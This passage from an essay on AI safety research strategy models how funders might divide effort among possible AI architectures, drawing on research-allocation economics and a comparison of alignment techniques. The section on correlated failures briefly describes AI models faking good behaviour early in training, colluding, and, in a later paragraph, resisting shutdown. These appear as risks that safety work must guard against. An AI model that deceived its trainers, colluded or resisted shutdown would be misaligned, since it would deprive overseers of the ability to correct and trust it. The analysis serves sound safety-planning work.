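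ARIA narrowly avoided this problem. If it had awarded the £18 million grant a few months earlier, an organisation might have spent years building abilities that ordinary models were about to acquire anyway. ARIA could redirect the money fairly easily, but a researcher who has spent five years specialising in one unusual design will find it harder to change direction.

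## How to divide research effort among possible architectures

Neither Krakovna's 2017 plan nor Google DeepMind's 2025 plan includes a rule for how much effort to give each possible architecture. A simple model can provide one and show which facts the rule depends on. The numbers below are only illustrations, because nobody has measured most of these quantities for AI safety.

### A model with three architectures

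Suppose developers will deploy exactly one of several architectures, and p_i is the probability that they choose architecture i. Safety researchers have X units of effort to divide, and they spend x_i units on architecture i. Their chance of solving its safety problem in time is

1 − e^(−k·x_i)

The chance of solving the problem starts at zero and approaches 1 as effort increases, with each unit of effort adding less than the one before. The larger the constant k, the faster the chance rises. Reaching a 50% chance takes (ln 2)/k units of effort, which is about 14 units if k is 0.05 and 69 if k is 0.01.

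The field wants to maximise its overall chance of having a solution for whatever developers deploy:

S = Σ p_i(1 − e^(−k·x_i)), with Σ x_i = X

One more unit on architecture i raises S by about k·p_i·e^(−k·x_i). If that gain were larger for one architecture than for another, moving some effort would help. At the best division, the gains must therefore be equal for any two architectures that receive effort:

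p_1·e^(−k·x_1) = p_2·e^(−k·x_2)

Taking logarithms gives

x_1 − x_2 = (1/k)·ln(p_1/p_2)

An architecture gets nothing if even its first unit would add less than the last unit spent elsewhere.

Suppose a favourite has an 80% chance of deployment, a challenger 15% and an outsider 5%. There are 100 units of research effort to divide, and k is 0.05. The formula gives the favourite 33.5 more units than the challenger and 55.5 more than the outsider.

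| Division | Favourite | Challenger | Outsider | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 63 | 29.5 | 7.5 | 0.90 |
| In proportion to probability | 80 | 15 | 5 | 0.88 |
| Equal | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0.81 |
| Favourite only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |

With these numbers, even a funder who ignored the probabilities and split the money equally would do slightly better than one who funded only the favourite. After 63 units, researchers have a 96% chance of solving the favourite's problem. Spending another 37 units there would raise the overall chance of success by only 3 percentage points, while spending them on the other two architectures would raise it by 13.

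If progress is harder, with k at 0.01, the whole budget should go to the favourite, because the formula gives a gap of 167 units between the favourite and the challenger, which is more than the budget. The chance of success is then 0.51, compared with 0.42 under the earlier division.

What matters is k multiplied by the budget, because the challenger deserves some effort only if

kX > ln(p_1/p_2)

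If k is 0.05, a field with fewer than 33 units should work only on the favourite. It should add the challenger at 33 units and the outsider at 77. A small field may therefore be right to concentrate its effort while a larger field with the same beliefs about the future is right to spread it out.

The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher derived the same formula for two options in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagined chemists choosing between two methods of working out a molecule's structure. The derivation assumes that at most one method will succeed, that the number of chemists is fixed, and that everyone can recognise a correct answer. The last assumption is the riskiest to apply to safety research, because a safety method can look successful in tests and fail later.

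The assumption that a single architecture will win is also doubtful for AI. If developers were certain to deploy two architectures side by side, and a failure in either would be catastrophic, researchers would have to solve both problems. Splitting effort equally would then be best, whatever the value of k.

### Hedging without any dislike of variance

Advocates of a broad research portfolio sometimes compare it to an investor's, but some safety researchers reject the analogy. They argue that investors diversify because they will accept a lower average return to get a steadier one. In safety research, they say, steadiness has no value of its own, so effort should go wherever it most reduces the expected risk of catastrophe.

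The objectors are right about the goal, but it doesn't imply concentrating effort on the favourite. The model maximises the expected chance of success with no penalty for variance, and it still spreads effort when k is 0.05, because each extra unit on the favourite achieves less than the one before. An investor's dollar, by contrast, earns about the same return whether it is the first or the thousandth in a fund. Diversification is therefore right here because of diminishing returns, rather than because it reduces variance, as in finance.

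Returns might also increase with effort, at least at first. A researcher working alone may achieve little, and a safety method may be useless until it is mature. Kitcher modeled this possibility with an S-shaped curve, on which progress starts slowly, speeds up once enough people are involved, and then levels off.

Suppose the field has 100 units of research effort and two architectures each have a 40% chance of deployment. If a complete solution for either one takes 200 units, Kitcher's curve gives a 50% chance of solving one architecture's problem with 100 units, but only about 16% with 50. The chance of having a solution for the architecture that is deployed is then 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20, if all the effort goes to one architecture, and 0.8 × 0.16, or about 0.13, if it is split evenly. If a complete solution took only 40 units, the budget would cover both architectures, and splitting it would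 be far better.

A researcher who is much more productive in one subject should usually keep working on it, even if the field needs to cover several architectures. The field can do this by having different people specialise in different ones.

Without a planner, researchers may not divide themselves sensibly among architectures. Kitcher pointed out that if every scientist picks the most promising method, they all pick the same one. Scientists who want prizes may spread out more sensibly, because a crowded method leaves each of them a smaller share of the credit. When a method's chance of success rises quickly with effort, prize-seekers divide themselves roughly in proportion to each method's chance of success.

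In the three-architecture example, though, this incentive is too weak. Suppose 100 researchers all work on the favourite and have equal chances of winning a prize if it succeeds. Each then has a 0.79% chance of the prize. Someone who moved alone to the challenger would have a 0.73% chance, so nobody would move without being paid to, even though one person's move would add about 26 times as much to the field's chance of success as it took away.

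### When work carries over

The model has so far treated work on one architecture as useless for the others. Let t be the transfer between architectures, from 0 if nothing carries over to 1 if everything does. The effective effort on architecture i is then

y_i = x_i + t(X − x_i)

and the best gap becomes

x_1 − x_2 = ln(p_1/p_2) / (k(1 − t))

Transfer widens the gap because work on the favourite already provides some protection against surprises. The table keeps k at 0.05.

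| Transfer | Best division (favourite, challenger, outsider) | Success with best division | Success with favourite only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63, 29.5, 7.5 | 0.897 | 0.795 |
| 0.2 | 70, 29, 1 | 0.947 | 0.921 |
| 0.5 | 83.5, 16.5, 0 | 0.980 | 0.978 |

Hedging adds 10 percentage points if no research value carries over between architectures, but only about 0.1 percentage points if half of it does. The smaller gain would hardly justify running a second programme.

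*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that lessons from today's models will be relevant to later ones if those are largely scaled-up versions. It also expresses doubt that approaches with no sign of working on current models will succeed on future ones. This is reasonable if future models are largely scaled-up versions of today's, but a funder hedges mainly in case they aren't.

A single value of t is also too simple, because transfer depends on the method and on the architectures involved. Most methods should transfer well between an ordinary transformer and a looped one, though monitors that depend on written reasoning should not. Transfer may be much lower between language models and brain-like AI, as Byrnes expects. A separate programme is therefore most useful for designs that differ from the favourite in ways that break existing methods, and may not be needed for a design that is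 merely new.

A funder could also pay for general research, such as work on sandboxes or proof checkers, which helps with every architecture. Suppose a unit of it counts as g units for each of the three. Before anyone has done any work, a first unit on the favourite is worth 0.8k and a first general unit is worth gk, so general research is better only if g is more than 0.8. At the best division in the original example, an extra unit of specific work is equally valuable on any of the three architectures. An extra general unit is worth 3g times as much, so g only has to be more than a third. The case for general research therefore gets stronger as the obvious specific work gets done.

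### Waiting for the winner

A funder could also keep some effort in reserve until it is clear which architecture has won. All of the reserve would then go to research on that architecture, but the work would start late. Let s be the fraction of its value that the work keeps despite starting late.

In the model, a reserved unit is equivalent to a unit of general research, because it helps whichever architecture wins. A reserve therefore becomes worthwhile when s exceeds a third. If s is 0.5, the best plan puts 28 units into the favourite now and reserves 72, for a success chance of 0.93. Using all 100 units now gives 0.90, and reserving them all gives 0.92.

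If progress builds up steadily, s is roughly the warning time researchers get divided by the time their work takes. The evidence for transformers was fairly strong by the end of 2018, 17 months before GPT-3. For a method that takes four years to develop, s would be about 0.35, which barely justifies a reserve. If the method is useless until it is complete, s is zero.

Researchers can get much less warning. Outsiders first read about Astra's reported looping two days before OpenAI released the model. Researchers also have to notice the warning and act on it, and the historical lag of about five years suggests the field as a whole has not done so quickly. A reserve needs researchers who can switch topics and a funder who has decided in advance what would trigger the switch.

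Waiting has another disadvantage if harm can occur in the meantime. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers during 18 months of rapid progress. In the model, safety knowledge lowers every later danger, so it helps more the earlier it is gained. Under the main assumptions, if the company moves computing from customers to safety research, it should therefore do so early.

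Gan also finds that committing to a constant plan before knowing how safety research works loses little, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. That result covers a limited set of plans and assumptions, and it concerns uncertainty about safety research, not about which architecture will be deployed. It is still a reason to doubt that more information is always worth waiting for.

### Parallel projects and cheap tests

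Economists have studied the similar choice of whether to develop several technologies at once or one after another. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommended that the US Air Force develop competing designs in parallel when it wanted a large advance, didn't know which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system.

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) describes an example from Nelson's 1961 article on parallel R&D. A prototype fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise, finishing the aircraft takes $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at the same time and choose the best. Scherer added the option of building them one at a time and stopping at the first good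 design.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Building two prototypes in parallel is cheaper and faster than building one, because it reduces the risk of an expensive mistake. Building them one after the other is cheaper still but takes longer. Scherer found that parallel work becomes more attractive as the benefits of success grow, because a delay then loses more value.

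The atomic bomb project was an extreme case. American officials initially backed five ways of producing the bomb material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. The methods' ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. One of the two that looked best in December 1941 proved unworkable at the time, and officials cancelled its production plant less than a year later.

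In both examples, the sponsor can choose the winner after seeing the results. A safety funder can't, because AI developers choose the architecture. If researchers solve the safety problem of a design that nobody deploys, only the part of their work that transfers to other designs is useful. Nelson's argument therefore supports cheap tests more strongly than it supports full programmes for every design. The trial of three interpretability tools on Mamba and RWKV was a cheap test of this kind, since it showed which tools would need rebuilding without anyone rebuilding them all.

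Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out which option to test first when only one can be tested at a time. In one example, a company can investigate two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to investigate and will save either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. After allowing for interest, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet the company should start with omega, because success would make alpha unnecessary and failure would still leave alpha available. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

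Weitzman's rule gives each option a score that depends only on that option. If an option costs c and pays R with probability p, and delay costs nothing, the score is

z = R − c/p

The searcher tries the option with the highest score first, and stops once the best result so far exceeds the score of every untried option. If two options have the same expected profit, the searcher first tries the one less likely to succeed, because its success would be large enough to end the search.

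The rule assumes that the options are independent, that the searcher can return to an earlier result, and that there is no binding deadline or parallel work. It fits a search among safety techniques for one architecture better than a choice among architectures. Even in that search, a deadline would weaken the advice to start with a long shot, because there might be no time left for the fallback.

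### How a good option can disappear

Waiting for a winner also assumes that somebody is producing the evidence. Kevin Zollman modelled groups of researchers who use whichever of two treatments they think is better and share their results. One treatment works 50% of the time and the other 50.1%. If the better treatment has a run of poor results by chance, a group that shares everything may abandon it, and then nobody collects the results that would correct the mistake. In his 2007 and 2010 simulations, groups that shared less learned more slowly but were more likely to settle on the better treatment.

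Something like this may have happened in medicine. In 1954, a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the human stomach. On the usual account, most researchers then dropped the correct idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and the idea took about three decades to recover.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings. Sharing less helped only when there were few researchers, each round produced little data, and the options were almost equally good. When learning was easier, sharing less only slowed the group down. The simulations are therefore not a good reason for safety researchers to keep results to themselves.

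A safer lesson is to keep some diversity temporarily. A funder can pay a few people to keep working on an unfashionable design and share everything they find. This matters most when small experiments can't clearly show which design is better, as with the transformer and the LSTM. The funder should also set a date to review the support, because in Zollman's 2010 simulations, groups that were both poorly connected and very stubborn often failed to agree on anything.

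### When every method fails together

Spreading safety research across architectures offers little protection if one problem can defeat the work on all of them. The same is true of combining safety techniques within one architecture. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincide.

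Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail:

- developers won't accept the cost in money or performance
- capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- a model learns early in training to fake good behaviour
- AI systems collude
- narrow training on something bad, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly
- checking work is no easier than doing it
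- a model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations

The table shortens their results.

| Technique | Conditions that may defeat it |
|---|---|
| Human feedback | All except cost and collusion |
| AI feedback based on written principles | All except cost |
| Weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | All except cost |
| Debate between AI systems before a human judge | All except early faking; cost is unclear |
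| Representation engineering, which edits a model's internal values | Early faking and dangerous generalisation |
| Scientist AI | Cost; perhaps capability jumps and collusion |
| Iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs and trains a stronger one on the results | Cost and dangerous generalisation; perhaps early faking and collusion |

The three techniques that are easiest to adopt on current models are the two kinds of feedback and weak-to-strong training, and they share nearly all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai attribute this largely to the standard training process that all three rely on. A company that uses all three may therefore have much less protection than three independent techniques would give. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since dangerous generalisation is the only problem that clearly affects both.

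These judgements come from reasoning about the techniques, not from experiments, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. The table also can't show how often techniques would fail together. For example, two methods might both be vulnerable to early faking, but one might catch most of the cases the other missed.

Even so, the principle can reverse the obvious choice between projects. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding a new method that fails 8% of the time, but only in cases where the existing safeguard also fails, would cut the combined failure rate to 8%. Adding a method that fails 30% of the time, independently of the existing safeguard, would cut it to 3%.

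The allocation model can include a shared failure too. Suppose there is a probability c that some common problem, such as dangerous generalisation, defeats the work on every architecture. Overall success becomes

(1 − c) × S

If c is 0.2, success in the original example falls from 0.90 to 0.72. No division among the three architectures can recover the loss, because the factor 1 − c applies to all of them.

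However, researchers can also work on the shared problem directly. If effort reduces c at the same rate as it solves the other problems, with k at 0.05, the best plan is to spend about 25 units on the shared problem, 54 on the favourite and 21 on the challenger. This raises the probability of success to 0.80. The outsider gets nothing, because effort is more useful on a likely problem that threatens every architecture than on an architecture that is unlikely to be deployed.

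Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some alignment methods in reserve. If models trained in the usual way began to seriously resist shutdown, developers would benefit from having another training method ready. These methods have to be developed before the problem appears, which requires early research as well as uncommitted money.

### What a funder would need to estimate

To use the model, a funder needs to estimate the probability of each architecture, the value of k, the amount of transfer, the likely warning time and the chance of a shared failure. Some errors in these estimates do more harm than others. The table shows what happens when the funder chooses the best division for what they believe, but something else is true. The inputs are the same as in the original example except where a row lists a change.

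| Funder believes | Truth | Success with funder's division | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities 80%, 15%, 5% | 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.856 | 0.863 |
| Probabilities 80%, 15%, 5% | 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.773 | 0.824 |
| k = 0.05 | k = 0.01 | 0.416 | 0.506 |
| k = 0.01 | k = 0.05 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
| No transfer | Transfer of 0.5 | 0.977 | 0.980 |
| Transfer of 0.5 | No transfer | 0.872 | 0.897 |

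The loss from a moderate error in the probabilities is less than one percentage point. The probabilities affect the division only through a logarithm, so doubling the ratio between two of them always shifts the gap by 14 units. An error in k changes the whole gap in proportion, and the loss from a fivefold error is 9 or 10 points. A fivefold error is large, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but an error that large is quite possible because nobody has measured k.

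The direction of an error in estimating transfer matters more than its size. A funder loses 0.25 points by wrongly assuming that nothing carries over, but 2.5 points by wrongly assuming that half does. A funder whose estimate is above about two thirds will fund only the favourite and could lose 10 points.

Overconfidence about the favourite does similar harm. Forecasters on Metaculus gave transformers a 98% chance of leading in January 2027, while Manifold traders gave 64%. In a model with only two options, a funder would put 89 units into transformers using the 98% forecast and 56 using the 64% forecast. If 64% were correct, relying on 98% would reduce success from 0.92 to 0.79. The opposite mistake would reduce it only from 0.98 to 0.94. Better forecasts are therefore most valuable when they stop a funder from dropping an option.

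Markets and surveys already produce estimates of the probabilities, and experiments on new networks can measure transfer one method at a time. Estimates of k are much scarcer, but a funder could begin by asking research leaders how many researcher-years would give them an even chance of solving a given safety problem. Dividing ln 2 by the answer gives k. If some leaders' answers amount to 14% of the field's budget and others' to 69%, the funder would fund three architectures based on the first estimate but only one based on the second.
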